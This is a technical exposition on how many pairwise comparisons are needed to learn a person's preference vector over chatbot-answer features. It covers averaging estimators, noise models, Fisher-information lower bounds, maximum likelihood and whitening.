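The learning curves give the average error, but with many features the error varies little from one set of comparisons to another. The curves suggest that from about 5,500 features, the thesis formula gives too few comparisons for even the best estimator. The counting bound proves this only at much larger numbers of features. The curves also show that the counting bound is too low by a factor of seven or eight, and that the classical upper bound of 75,000 comparisons for 100 features is far more than a typical feasible vector needs.

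The better estimate, the center of the feasible region, takes more computation. Linear programming quickly returns a feasible vector, often one at a corner. To find the center, the learner has to average many points spread evenly over the region, usually generated by a random walk when there are many features.

### The same fast rate in other problems

For a fixed number of features, the error falls as 1/k. Jourdan and colleagues find the same rate when they estimate a distribution from pairs of draws and noise-free preferences between them. In their setting, the unknown parameter governs both the draws and the preferences, so the draws are informative even without the preferences. For a normal distribution in n dimensions, averaging the draws estimates the mean with an error of order √(n/k). In the preference-vector problem, the features of two chatbot answers give no information about what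 a person likes until that person chooses between them.

The role of the dimension differs too. For a normal distribution with known covariance, Jourdan and colleagues prove an upper bound of order n^(3/2)/k, up to logarithmic factors, once k is much larger than n². Their lower bound is of order n/k, and they leave open the factor of √n between the two.

Geometry explains the extra √n in the upper bound. A preference between two draws shows which side of the plane midway between them the mean is on. In many dimensions, the line joining two random draws is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Shifting the mean by ε in that direction therefore changes its distance from the plane by only about ε/√n, so the preference changes with probability of order ε/√n. By contrast, rotating a preference vector by ε changes an isotropic Gaussian comparison with probability ε/π, regardless of the number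 of features.

Their experiments also show how much the choice of estimate within the feasible region can matter. With 20 dimensions and few samples, an arbitrary feasible estimate did badly. The feasible point closest to the average of the draws did best in all their comparisons. For a normal distribution, this point is never farther from the true mean than the average is, because the feasible region is convex and contains the true mean. A learner of preference vectors has no such average to start from, so the center of the region is the natural choice.

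Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, replace the comparisons with a label on each draw, "good" if the draw's probability density exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. They again get an error of order 1/k, up to logarithms. As in the proof for preference vectors, they first bound the error rate of every parameter that fits the labels, then convert that error rate into a distance.

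If a parameter at distance t from the truth mislabels a fraction of draws proportional to t^κ, the error falls as k^(−1/κ). For isotropic Gaussian comparisons, the fraction is θ/π, so κ = 1 and the error falls as 1/k. If the fraction grew only as the square of the distance, the rate would drop to 1/√k even with perfect answers. If distant parameters never disagree, no number of answers will help. This happens with exponential distributions, where the smaller of two draws is always the more probable one, whatever the parameter. Comparisons therefore carry no information about the parameter, although good and bad labels still allow the fast 1/k rate.

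## Averaging the answers: from a tail bound to a number of comparisons

A learner can also estimate v* without tracking a feasible region. It keeps a running total, adding the difference vector x when the person picks the first option and subtracting it when the person picks the second. The estimate is the average of these terms, rescaled to length 1:

m = (y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ)/k, v̂ = m/‖m‖.

In the chatbot example, the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8) rejected the first answer when x was (3, 1), picked it when x was (1, 2), and would reject it when x is (2, −1). The total is −(3, 1) + (1, 2) − (2, −1) = (−4, 2), which gives v̂ = (−0.89, 0.45). This estimate is on the edge of the feasible arc, 27 degrees from v*, while the arc's midpoint was four degrees from v*.

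Averaging is much less accurate than fitting every answer when the answers are noise-free, but it tolerates wrong answers. It is also the simplest example of how to get a sample size from a concentration inequality. We find the expected value of the average, bound its deviation from that value, and solve for k. Throughout, x is standard normal.

### The expected value

Split x into the utility gap g = x·v* and a part b perpendicular to v*. Reversing b leaves g unchanged, and the person's answer depends on x only through g. Any given answer is therefore equally likely to come with b or with −b, so the average of y·b is zero. What remains points along v*:

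E[y x] = c v*, where c = E[y g].

With noise-free answers, y g = |g|, so c is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π), or about 0.80. Plan and Vershynin (2012) compare c to a signal-to-noise ratio in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*.

For random answers, let F be the answer curve, so that the person picks the first option with probability F(g). The expected answer is then 2F(g) − 1. Stein's lemma turns this into a formula for c. If g is standard normal and h is a differentiable function for which E|h′(g)| is finite, then

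E[g h(g)] = E[h′(g)].

In one dimension the lemma is an integration by parts, because the normal density φ satisfies φ′(t) = −tφ(t). Taking h = 2F − 1 gives

c = 2E[F′(g)],

which is twice the average slope of the answer curve. A flat curve, under which the person is nearly flipping a coin, gives a small c.

For Thurstone's model, the average slope is c = √(2/π) · β/√(1 + β²). For the Bradley–Terry model, c = 2β E[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of picking the first option. This has no closed form, but numerical integration gives 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.79 at β = 10. Plan and Vershynin show that this c is never below min(β, 1)/6. The noise-free curve jumps at zero and has no slope there, but both formulas approach √(2/π) as β grows.

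### The deviation

Write m = a v* + s, where a is the component of the average along v* and s is the sideways part, perpendicular to v*. If a is positive, the angular error satisfies

tan θ = ‖s‖/a.

The distribution of s is known exactly. For Gaussian x, the perpendicular part b is independent of the gap g. Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, prove that b is then independent of the answer y as well. Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by an independent sign produces another standard Gaussian vector, so s is an average of k such vectors in n − 1 dimensions. It follows that k‖s‖² is a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the chi-square tail bound gives

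P(k‖s‖² ≥ (n − 1) + 2√((n − 1)t) + 2t) ≤ exp(−t).

This holds however noisy the answers are. The sideways part has the same distribution for a perfectly consistent person as for one who answers by flipping a coin. Noise makes the estimate worse by reducing *a*.

The component a is the average of k independent terms Z = y g with mean c. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, because Z has no upper or lower limit. Instead, let M(λ) = E exp(λZ). Since |Z| = |g|, the sum M(λ) + M(−λ) equals 2 exp(λ²/2), so the product M(λ)M(−λ) is at most exp(λ²). Jensen's inequality gives M(λ) ≥ exp(λc), and therefore

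E exp(λ(c − Z)) = exp(λc) M(−λ) ≤ M(λ)M(−λ) ≤ exp(λ²).

Multiplying this bound over the k terms, applying Markov's inequality and choosing λ = r/2 yields

P(a ≤ c − r) ≤ exp(−kr²/4).

### Solving for k

Allow each of the two bounds to fail with probability δ/2, which means setting t = ln(2/δ) in the first. If k is at least 16t/c², the second bound ensures that a is at least c/2, so the error is at most 2‖s‖/c. Because 2√((n − 1)t) is at most (n − 1) + t, the first bound ensures that k‖s‖² is at most 2(n − 1) + 3t. Requiring an error of at most ε then gives

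k ≥ (8(n − 1) + 12 ln(2/δ))/(c²ε²).

This many comparisons are enough for any ε up to 0.86. The sample size is thus of order (n + ln(1/δ))/(c²ε²).

Plan and Vershynin's 2012 analysis of the same estimator gave a count that grew as 1/ε⁴. Plan and colleagues improved this to 1/ε² by splitting the average into its two parts. With answers of ±1, their formula for the mean squared distance between m and c v* becomes (n − c²)/k. To bound the error in v̂ using the error in m, they use a general inequality that doubles the error bound and so quadruples the count. Working with the angle directly avoids most of this increase, because an error in a mainly changes the length of m, and rescaling removes that change.

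For example, with ten features and noise-free answers, the mean of ‖s‖² is 9/k and a is close to 0.80. The typical error is therefore about √(9/k)/0.80, which falls to ε = 0.1 at k = 1,414.

A guarantee at δ = 0.05 costs more. The formula above gives about 18,300 comparisons, mostly because it allows a to fall to half its expected value. With noise-free answers, Z is never negative, and the lower tail of a is no heavier than that of a normal variable with the same variance, (1 − c²)/k. We can also divide the 5% risk unequally:

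- With 4% for the sideways part, k‖s‖² stays below 26.2.
- With 1% for the component along v*, a stays above 0.798 − 1.83/√k.

Both hold with probability at least 95%, and the error is then below 0.1 if

√26.2/√k ≤ 0.1 · (0.798 − 1.83/√k).

The solution is k = 4,416. Even fewer comparisons, about 2,650, would be enough, because the exact 95% point of a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom is 16.9.

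### Wrong answers

Suppose that chance reverses each noise-free answer with probability η. The expected answer shrinks from ±1 to ±(1 − 2η), so

c = (1 − 2η)√(2/π),

and the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². With 10% of answers wrong, the learner needs 56% more comparisons. With 25% wrong it needs four times as many, and with 45% wrong a hundred times as many.

Servedio proposed essentially this estimator in *On PAC Learning Using Winnow, Perceptron, and a Perceptron-Like Algorithm* (1999), for difference vectors uniform on the unit sphere. The Perceptron algorithm adjusts its weights only after a wrong prediction, and Servedio points out that it cannot learn when some labels are wrong. Servedio's algorithm can, and Hsu and Mazumdar give its sample complexity as at most of order n/((1 − 2η)²ε²). Putting x on the sphere means scaling every difference vector to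 length 1 before averaging. For ten Gaussian features and noise-free answers, this lowers the typical number of comparisons slightly, from 1,414 to about 1,345.

The table shows how the answer curve affects the typical count for ten features and ε = 0.1, without the rescaling to length 1.

| How the person answers | c | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 0.80 | 1,410 |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 10 | 0.79 | 1,460 |
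| 10% of answers wrong | 0.64 | 2,210 |
| Thurstone, β = 1 | 0.56 | 2,830 |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | 0.41 | 5,270 |
| 25% of answers wrong | 0.40 | 5,650 |

A Bradley–Terry person with β = 10 gives about 5.5% wrong answers, but this raises the number of comparisons needed by only 3%. Most of the errors occur when the two options are almost equally good, and those comparisons contribute little to c. Random reversals also affect comparisons with large gaps, where a wrong answer moves the average much further in the wrong direction.

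A habit of choosing the first option on the screen does not bias the estimate either. If the person does this in one comparison out of five, without reading the options, the expected answer is 0.2 + 0.8 sign(g). The constant 0.2 contributes nothing to c because g has mean zero. The habit therefore increases the number of comparisons needed by as much as 10% of wrong answers would.

### Why the error falls only as 1/√k

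For noise-free answers, the center of the feasible region reaches an error of 0.1 with about 139 comparisons, a tenth as many as averaging requires. The gap widens as the target error ε shrinks, because the number of comparisons grows as n/ε for the center and as n/ε² for averaging. At ε = 0.01, the center requires about 1,390 comparisons and averaging about 141,000.

We can see where the difference comes from by rotating v* by 0.1 radians in some perpendicular direction w. This changes about 45 of the 1,414 answers, all of them near-ties. A learner that enforces every constraint needs only one of these answers to rule out the rotated vector. In the running total, the 45 changed answers produce a shift of about 113 along w. But the parts of all 1,414 terms perpendicular to v* also add up to a random error, with a standard deviation of √1414, or about 38, in each of the nine perpendicular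 directions. Together these nine errors have a typical length of 113, so the shift is no larger than the noise. As k grows, the shift grows in proportion to kε and the noise only as √k, so the shift stands out once k is of order 1/ε².

Plan and Vershynin's formulation shows the same weakness. They choose the vector v that maximizes the sum of the terms yᵢ xᵢ·v. Over all unit vectors, the maximizer is the rescaled average. A comparison with a utility gap of 2 contributes twenty times as much to this sum as one with a gap of 0.1, but only near-ties like the second can distinguish v* from vectors close to it.

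A different use of the average avoids this problem when answers are noise-free. In *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) look for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights that fits every answer. They use the average only in a constraint that sets the solution's scale and excludes the zero vector. This method loses the tolerance for errors, because wrong answers can leave no vector that fits them all.

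### Advantages and conditions

The running total consists of n numbers, however many comparisons the person makes. The learner can update it after each answer and then discard the comparison, so it needs only one pass over the data. Finding a feasible vector by linear programming normally requires keeping all k constraints.

The learner also does not need to know the answer curve. The formula for v̂ is the same for noise-free, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone answers, and c matters only for deciding how many comparisons to collect. Maximum likelihood estimation starts from an assumed curve, a choice that Plan and Vershynin argue is often somewhat arbitrary. Averaging requires only that c be positive, which holds if a larger utility gap never makes the better option less likely to win and sometimes makes it more likely.

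Recording only the choice also requires fewer extra comparisons than one might expect. Suppose the person could report the utility gap as a number, with a normal error of standard deviation σ. Multiplying each number by its x and averaging the results gives a typical count of (n − 1)(1 + σ²)/ε² comparisons. If the learner records only the sign of each number, the answers follow Thurstone's model with β = 1/σ, and the count rises by a factor of exactly π/2, or 57%. This factor is a fair measure of the information lost when σ is large. When the numbers are very precise, least squares would need far fewer comparisons than averaging.

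The first step requires that a person's choice depend on x only through the utility gap, and that x be Gaussian, or at least equally likely to point in any direction. The first assumption fails if the person reads more carefully when the two answers differ greatly in length. Their choices are then more reliable when the length difference is large, and the average overstates the weight on length. The second assumption fails in the earlier example with two features of ±1 and v* = (0.8, 0.6). The first feature decides every choice there, so the average converges to (1, 0), which is 37 degrees from v*, and more comparisons do not remove this error.

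The calculation also treats comparisons as independent, which fails when the same chatbot answer appears in several pairs. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the estimator for random pairs drawn from N items with Gaussian features. It proves that on the order of nN ln³N/ε² comparisons are enough if N is at least of order n/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

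The factor N in this bound is much larger than the typical error requires. Two random pairs share an item with probability of about 4/N. With noise-free answers, the sideways parts of two such comparisons have a correlation of 1/6 in each direction, while pairs without a common item are independent. The variance of s in each perpendicular direction is therefore about

1/k + 2/(3N),

instead of 1/k. Even an unlimited number of comparisons among N items is worth only about 1.5N independent ones. To reach a typical error of 0.1 with ten features, the learner needs at least 943 different chatbot answers, however often the person compares them.

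## Random answers: how the noise level sets the count

Averaging hardly benefits from very consistent answers. When answers are noise-free, using the center of the feasible region as the estimate takes far fewer comparisons than averaging. A better method should therefore improve much more than averaging does as the signal strength β rises.

Hsu and Mazumdar determined how much any method can gain. For Bradley–Terry answers and isotropic Gaussian x, they prove that the sample complexity, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

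- n/(β²ε²) if β is below about 1,
- n/(βε²) if β is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- n/ε if β is above about 1/ε.

Neighboring formulas match at the boundary between them. For ε = 0.1, the boundaries are near β = 1 and β = 10. Doubling β divides the count by four below the first boundary, halves it between the two, and doesn't change it above the second.

### What one comparison reveals about the direction

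Let f(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) be the logistic curve and g = x·v* the utility gap. The person picks the first option with probability f(βg), so the log-odds of this choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are βg. Rotating v* by a small angle ε toward a perpendicular unit vector w changes the gap by about ε x·w and the log-odds by about βε x·w.

How visible this change is depends on how unpredictable the answer was. An answer coded as 1 or 0 has variance f(βg)(1 − f(βg)), which equals the slope f′(βg). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply data respond to a parameter, is therefore

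I(β) = β² E[(x·w)² f′(βg)] = β² E[f′(βg)]

per comparison. The second step holds because x·w is independent of g and has variance 1. With many comparisons, the best estimators have an error variance of 1/(k I(β)) in each of the n − 1 directions perpendicular to v*. Setting the total equal to ε² gives

k ≈ (n − 1)/(ε² I(β)).

For small β, f′(βg) is close to 1/4 whatever the gap, so all gaps are about equally useful. Then I(β) is about β²/4, which gives the n/(β²ε²) rate.

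For large β, f′(βg) is close to zero unless the two options are nearly tied. As Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, larger gaps are of little use because the person almost certainly picks the better option, and slightly different weights would predict the same choice. Only about 0.8/β of comparisons have a gap smaller than 1/β, which is 4% at β = 20. At that β, 90% of the information comes from the 12% of comparisons in which the worse option has at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

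The total information still grows as β. A given rotation changes the log-odds of a near-tie in proportion to β, so the information in each near-tie grows as β², while the share of near-ties shrinks only as 1/β. As β grows, E[f′(βg)] approaches 1/(β√(2π)), which makes I(β) about 0.40β and the count about 2.5(n − 1)/(βε²).

The same calculation shows that averaging is good enough when β is small. The expected length of the average is c = 2β E[f′(βg)], so I(β) = βc/2, and averaging needs β/(2c) times as many comparisons as the information formula gives. That is 6% more at β = 0.5 and 21% more at β = 1, but more than twice as many at β = 3.

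### Three people with different signal strengths

The table applies the formula to ten features and ε = 0.1.

| β | Answers against own preference | Information per comparison | Comparisons by the formula | Comparisons by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.059 | 15,250 | 16,150 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.03 | 870 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 2.8% | 7.95 | 113 (too low) | 1,430 |

The numbers of comparisons needed for the first two people differ by a factor of 17.5, although the second still answers against their own preference one time in six.

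The formula fails for the third person. Of 113 comparisons, only four or five would have a gap below 1/β = 0.05, too few to determine the nine perpendicular components of the error. The formula also relies on the log-likelihood being nearly quadratic around v*, which is reasonable when rotating v* by ε changes the log-odds by less than about 1. That change is roughly βε, which is 2 here.

In general, k comparisons contain roughly k/β near-ties, and the formula n/(βε²) is valid only if there are at least about n of them. With k = n/(βε²), this means ε must be at most about 1/β. For larger ε, rotating the vector by ε reverses the preferred option in comparisons with gaps up to about ε, while noise affects only gaps up to about 1/β. Most of the answers that can distinguish the true vector from the rotated one are then practically noise-free, so the count is of order n/ε. For the third person,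 the noise-free learning curve suggests that at least about 139 comparisons are necessary.

### Why no method can do better

Noise cannot make the problem easier when x is Gaussian. Suppose a learner has noise-free answers and blurs each difference vector, replacing x with

x′ = (x + σz)/√(1 + σ²),

where z is a fresh standard normal vector. The blurred vector is again standard normal, but the recorded answer no longer always matches the sign of x′·v*. Working out the conditional distribution of x given x′ yields

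P(y = +1 | x′) = Φ(x′·v*/σ),

which is Thurstone's model with β = 1/σ. The logistic distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. If the learner draws σ from a suitable distribution for each comparison, the result is therefore Bradley–Terry data.

A learner can thus turn noise-free data into random answers with any β, so a method that works for random answers also works for noise-free ones with the same k. The noise-free lower bound of (n − 1)/(8eε) therefore applies at every signal strength. Hsu and Mazumdar extend Long's counting argument to allow for some wrong answers and get a bound that is weaker by a factor of about ln(1/ε)/ln ln(1/ε). They suspect that this loss comes from the proof, and the blurring argument confirms it.

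The other two lower bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data can tell one hypothesis from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the true and the false hypothesis assign to the observed answer. Take a true vector v and a rival v′, with gaps g = x·v and g′ = x·v′ and correlation ρ = v·v′. Both gaps are standard normal, so most terms cancel on average and the divergence per comparison is

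β E[f(βg)(g − g′)] = β(1 − ρ) E[g f(βg)] = β²(1 − ρ) E[f′(βg)].

The last step is Stein's lemma. Since 1 − ρ = ‖v − v′‖²/2, the divergence equals I(β)‖v − v′‖²/2.

For the lower bound, suppose v* is drawn at random from a small cap of the sphere with radius 4ε. A ball of radius 2ε covers at most a fraction 2^(−(n−1)) of this cap, so a learner with an average error of ε is in effect picking one of 2^(n−1) pieces. By Fano's inequality, reliably picking one of M possibilities requires data with information of order ln M about which is correct, and here ln M = (n − 1) ln 2. Two vectors in the cap are at most 8ε apart, so k comparisons provide at most 32k I(β)ε² of this information. Therefore k must be at least of order n/(I(β)ε²), which covers both the n/(β²ε²) and the n/(βε²) rates.

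Hsu and Mazumdar use a version of Fano's inequality designed for such random draws and obtain the explicit bound

k ≥ ((n − 1) ln 2 − ln 4)/(32ε²β min(β, 1.6)).

For the person with β = 0.5, this bound requires only 61 comparisons, while the information formula gives 15,250. The bound shows how the count depends on n, β and ε, but it can't be used to estimate the count itself.

It also falls to zero as β grows. With very consistent answers, a single comparison can make the true vector billions of times more probable than its rival. Such a comparison dominates the average log-ratio, although a much smaller ratio would be enough to rule out the rival.

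### Estimators that reach these rates

Averaging reaches the n/(β²ε²) rate. For β above 1, Hsu and Mazumdar analyze an estimator that considers only the comparisons a vector v predicts wrongly. It adds up the sizes |x·v| of the predicted gaps in those comparisons and chooses the unit vector with the smallest total. Averaging minimizes a similar sum in which the correctly predicted comparisons also count, with a negative sign. Leaving them out removes most of the sideways noise from large gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε if

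k ≥ C(n ln(n/ε) + ln(1/δ)) · (1/(βε²) + 1/ε),

where C is a constant. The two terms in the last bracket correspond to the second and third rates. When β is at least about 10/ε, the learner can ignore the sizes of the gaps too and choose the vector that contradicts the fewest answers.

None of these estimators uses the value of β. A learner can tell whether averaging is adequate by finding the best-fitting vector and checking what share of the answers it contradicts. A high share indicates a low β.

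Both of the newer estimators are hard to compute because they require minimizing a function over the sphere, where a search can get stuck at a vector that is only locally best. In 2025, Namiko Matsumoto and Arya Mazumdar showed that a fast iterative algorithm based on the sum of wrongly predicted gaps comes close to the optimal rate. Hsu and Mazumdar had left open whether maximum likelihood, the most common method, is also optimal.

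### When the maximum likelihood estimator exists

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the vector, of any length, that makes the observed answers most probable. Its direction estimates v* and its length estimates β. The MLE doesn't exist if some vector fits every answer, because lengthening that vector always makes every answer more probable.

For isotropic Gaussian features and β of at least about 3, Chardon and colleagues prove that the MLE exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

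k ≥ Cβ(n + ln(1/δ)).

This condition is also necessary, apart from the value of C. With far fewer than βn comparisons, the chance that the MLE exists shrinks at least exponentially in √n. In 2020, Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur found the exact threshold when n and k grow in proportion. For large β, this threshold is very close to k = βn.

The threshold is surprisingly high, given that βn comparisons contain about 0.55n wrong answers, all of which the true vector v* contradicts. But the learner can adjust n weights, and below the threshold this is usually enough to find another vector that fits every answer. In the example with β = 20, the 113 comparisons would include about three wrong answers. The threshold is near 200, so a vector that fits all 113 answers probably exists.

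Once k is above a multiple of βn, the direction of the MLE has an error of order

√(n/(kβ)).

This matches the lower bound without a logarithmic factor and answers Hsu and Mazumdar's question. At k = βn, the error is of order 1/β, so the MLE becomes available at the accuracy where the n/(βε²) rate begins.

With fewer comparisons, the learner can limit the length of the fitted vector so that a maximum always exists. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, study this version for Thurstone answers with a fairly high signal strength. Below about βn comparisons, up to logarithms, its direction has an error of order n ln(k)/k, as if the answers were noise-free. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, summarize the optimal error for β above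 1 in one formula, again up to logarithms:

max(√(n/(kβ)), n/k).

Every local maximum of the logistic likelihood is a global maximum, so gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood finds the MLE whenever it exists, though it can be slow for people who answer consistently. Chen and Mazumdar prove that, with enough comparisons, gradient descent started from zero with a small step size converges within a number of iterations of order β³ ln(k/n).

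### Estimating the strength of a preference

A higher β makes the direction easier to learn but β itself harder to estimate. Whatever β is, the person picks each option half the time in an exact tie and almost always picks the better option when the gap g is large, so only intermediate gaps, around 1/β, are informative about β. The Fisher information about β is E[g² f′(βg)] per comparison, or about 1.3/β³ for large β, so an efficient estimate from k comparisons has a standard error of about 0.87√(β³/k).

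Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, prove that for β of at least 1 no method can improve on the order √(β³/k), even if someone tells the learner the true direction. The number of features does not appear in this limit. It does affect the MLE, for which they prove an error of at most order

√(β³/k) + β²n/k,

up to logarithms.

The second term appears to reflect overestimation of β. The MLE fits n weights to the answers, including those that are wrong by chance, so the person looks more consistent than they are. If some vector fits every answer, the estimated β is infinite. Sur and Candès (2018) described this bias for data with many features relative to the number of observations in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, and noted that the MLE can give near-certain predictions for outcomes that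 are far from certain.

When k is much larger than n, Chen and Mazumdar predict an average overestimate of

n/(2βk E[g² f′(βg)]),

which is about 0.38β²n/k for large β. They derive it in the limit where n and k grow in proportion, and it matches their simulations closely. For β = 5, 166 features and 4,000 comparisons, it predicts an average estimate of about 5.5. Nobody has yet proved that the bias must be this large for finite n and k.

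Their corrected estimator splits the comparisons into three groups:

1. The first group gives an MLE, of which the learner keeps the direction v̂.
2. With v̂ held fixed, the learner fits only the length to the second group. This tends to give too small a value, because the error in v̂ makes the person look less consistent.
3. The third group shows how far v̂ is from v*. For each comparison, the learner multiplies x by the difference between the actual answer and its predicted probability, and keeps the part perpendicular to v̂. If v̂ were exact, these parts would average zero. Their products across different pairs of comparisons estimate the squared length of the true average, and this determines the correction.

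The result has an error of order √(β³/k), which is optimal. Combined with the direction of the MLE, it also gives an optimal estimate of the whole vector βv*. In simulations with β = 1 and hundreds to thousands of features, its errors were much smaller than those of the MLE.

### What this means for measuring preference strengths

Ranking a chatbot's answers requires only the direction of the preference vector. Predicting how often a person will choose the worse of two answers also requires β. When the answers differ in utility by 0.5, a person with β = 5 picks the worse one 7.6% of the time, but estimating β as 5.5 gives a prediction of 6.0%.

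Based on the Fisher information, estimating β with a standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 comparisons at β = 0.5, 400 at β = 3 and 1,550 at β = 20. Low and high values of β take more comparisons because a nearly random person's answers barely depend on the gap, and a very consistent person rarely gives wrong answers. At β = 3, learning the direction takes 870 comparisons, which are also enough to estimate β with a standard error of about 7%.

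The bias matters most when the learner compares people who answered different numbers of questions. Suppose two people both have β = 5 in a model with 20 features. The formula predicts an average estimate of about 5.6 for the person with 400 comparisons and 5.06 for the person with 4,000. The first person would seem to hold stronger preferences only because they answered fewer questions. Subtracting the predicted bias, or using the corrected estimator, removes most of this difference.

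If some vector fits every answer, the data put no upper limit on β. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer show that, with high probability, one can tell from the length of the fitted vector whether there are enough comparisons to estimate β. If there are too few, one can conclude from the length only that β is at least of order k/(n ln k). They caution that the constants in their theorem are too large for small samples.

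The value of β also depends on the assumed answer curve. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer prove that if the answers follow Thurstone's model but the learner fits a logistic curve, the fitted direction still converges to v*. The fitted length, however, converges to a different value from Thurstone's β, about 1.8 times as large for very consistent people. Strengths estimated with different curves therefore can't be compared without conversion.

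## Unequal variances, correlated features and shifted means

Real features are rarely isotropic. Chatbot answers may differ a lot in length but little in clarity, long answers may tend to be clearer, and a newer chatbot may write better answers than an older one. How much this matters depends on the person's preference vector, because the same comparisons can be very informative about one vector and nearly useless for another.

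### Where the boundaries fall

With two features and noise-free answers, accuracy depends on how many boundary lines fall close to v* on the circle. Let w be a unit vector perpendicular to v*, and split x into the utility gap g = x·v* and the perpendicular part b = x·w. Rotating v* toward w by a small angle t changes the gap from g to about g + tb. The preferred option changes only if g lies between 0 and −tb, an interval of length t|b|. This happens with probability of about tD, where

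D = p(0) · E(|b| given g = 0)

and p(0) is the probability density of g at zero. D is the density of boundaries at v*, per radian and per comparison. It is high when near-ties are common and when options that tie still differ a lot in their features.

For an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1, p(0) is 1/√(2π) and the mean of |b| is √(2/π). Their product is 1/π, the uniform density found earlier. For other distributions and small ε, the number of comparisons is 1/(πD) times the number for the isotropic Gaussian.

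Now let x be any normal vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σₓ, and let σ be the standard deviation of g. Then p(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), and among ties b has standard deviation √(det Σₓ)/σ. This gives

D = √(det Σₓ)/(πσ²).

Suppose length differences have a standard deviation of 1, clarity differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, so that √(det Σₓ) = 0.1. A person who cares only about length has σ = 1 and D = 0.1/π, a tenth of the isotropic value. One who cares only about clarity has σ = 0.1 and D = 10/π. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the isotropic case takes 470 comparisons. Learning the preference takes about 4,700 comparisons for the person who cares about length and about 46 for the one who cares about clarity.

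A preference for clarity is easier to detect than a preference for length, even though clarity hardly varies, because two answers usually differ much more in length. If the second person gave length even a small weight, length would often decide the choice, so a few dozen choices are enough to show that this weight is close to zero. A small weight on clarity would change almost none of the first person's choices, so that weight is harder to rule out.

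Each comparison contributes one boundary line, so having more boundaries in some directions means having fewer in others. In this example, the unequal variances help only people whose v* is within 17.5 degrees of the clarity axis, which is about a fifth of all directions. If v* is equally likely to point in any direction, the average number of comparisons is about five times the isotropic number.

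Correlation has a similar effect. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that longer answers are usually clearer. A person who values length and clarity equally then needs three times as many comparisons as in the isotropic case. The person with v* = (−0.6, 0.8), who likes clear answers but dislikes long ones, needs 61% fewer than in the isotropic case, because typical differences in length and clarity partly cancel for this person and produce many near-ties.

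### Whitening

With n features, the learner can reduce the problem to the isotropic one by whitening, a linear change of coordinates. Write x = Σₓ^(1/2) z, where z is standard normal. Then

x·v* = z·(Σₓ^(1/2) v*),

so the person's choices are the same as those of someone who compares isotropic features z with a preference vector u* in the direction of Σₓ^(1/2) v*. The learner estimates u* by any method for isotropic features, multiplies the estimate û by Σₓ^(−1/2), and rescales the result to length 1.

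The last step can enlarge the error. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σₓ, which are the variances of x in the directions where it varies most and least. Their ratio κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. If û is a small angle t away from u*, then û is approximately u* + tw for some perpendicular unit vector w. Multiplying by Σₓ^(−1/2) turns u* into a vector of length at least 1/√λ_max, and tw into one of length at most t/√λ_min. The new angle is therefore at most about

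t · √(λ_max/λ_min) = t√κ.

Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, prove a sharp version for angles of any size. If φ is the angle before the map and ψ the angle after it, then

tan(ψ/2) ≤ √κ · tan(φ/2).

For κ = 100, an error of 1 degree can grow to 10 degrees, and an error of 20 degrees can grow to 121 degrees. Small errors grow most when v* points in the direction of greatest variance and the error points in the direction of least variance, as with the person who cares only about length.

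To get within ε of v*, it is therefore enough to get within about ε/√κ of u*. For noise-free answers, the isotropic rate of n/ε then gives

k ≥ C√κ (n + ln(1/δ))/ε

for some constant C. The learner doesn't need to know Σₓ for this. A vector fits all the answers in the original coordinates exactly when its whitened version fits them in the new ones, so the bound holds for any vector that linear programming returns.

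Predicting choices is no harder than in the isotropic case, because the share of wrong predictions is the whitened angle divided by π. With κ = 100, an estimate that mispredicts 1% of choices can still be 18 degrees away from the true weights.

The factor √κ is a worst case in another respect. Suppose a person cares only about the first of ten features, and the first nine features have a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth 0.1. The estimate's error is initially spread evenly over nine perpendicular directions, and mapping the estimate back stretches only one of them tenfold. The average squared error grows by a factor of (8 + 100)/9 = 12, so the typical error grows 3.5-fold. For ε = 0.1, a learner that uses the center of the feasible region then needs about 480 comparisons instead of 139. If all nine other features had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would need about 1,390.

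Part of this penalty depends on the choice of units. Measuring clarity in tenths of a point would raise its standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 and make the two-feature example isotropic. But v* would then contain the weight on a tenth of a point, and the weight on a full point would be as hard to learn as before, because new units don't add information to the choices. Rescaling also cannot remove correlation. Two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 still have κ = 9.

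### When one source is better than the other

Whitening does not remove a non-zero mean. Suppose the first answer always comes from a newer chatbot, and the mean of x·v* is m standard deviations above zero. The normal density at zero is then multiplied by exp(−m²/2), so near-ties are about 7 times rarer at m = 2 and 90 times rarer at m = 3. If the shift points along v* and the variances are equal, the number of comparisons needed for two features at ε = 0.1 rises from 46 to about 340 at m = 2 and 4,100 at m = 3.

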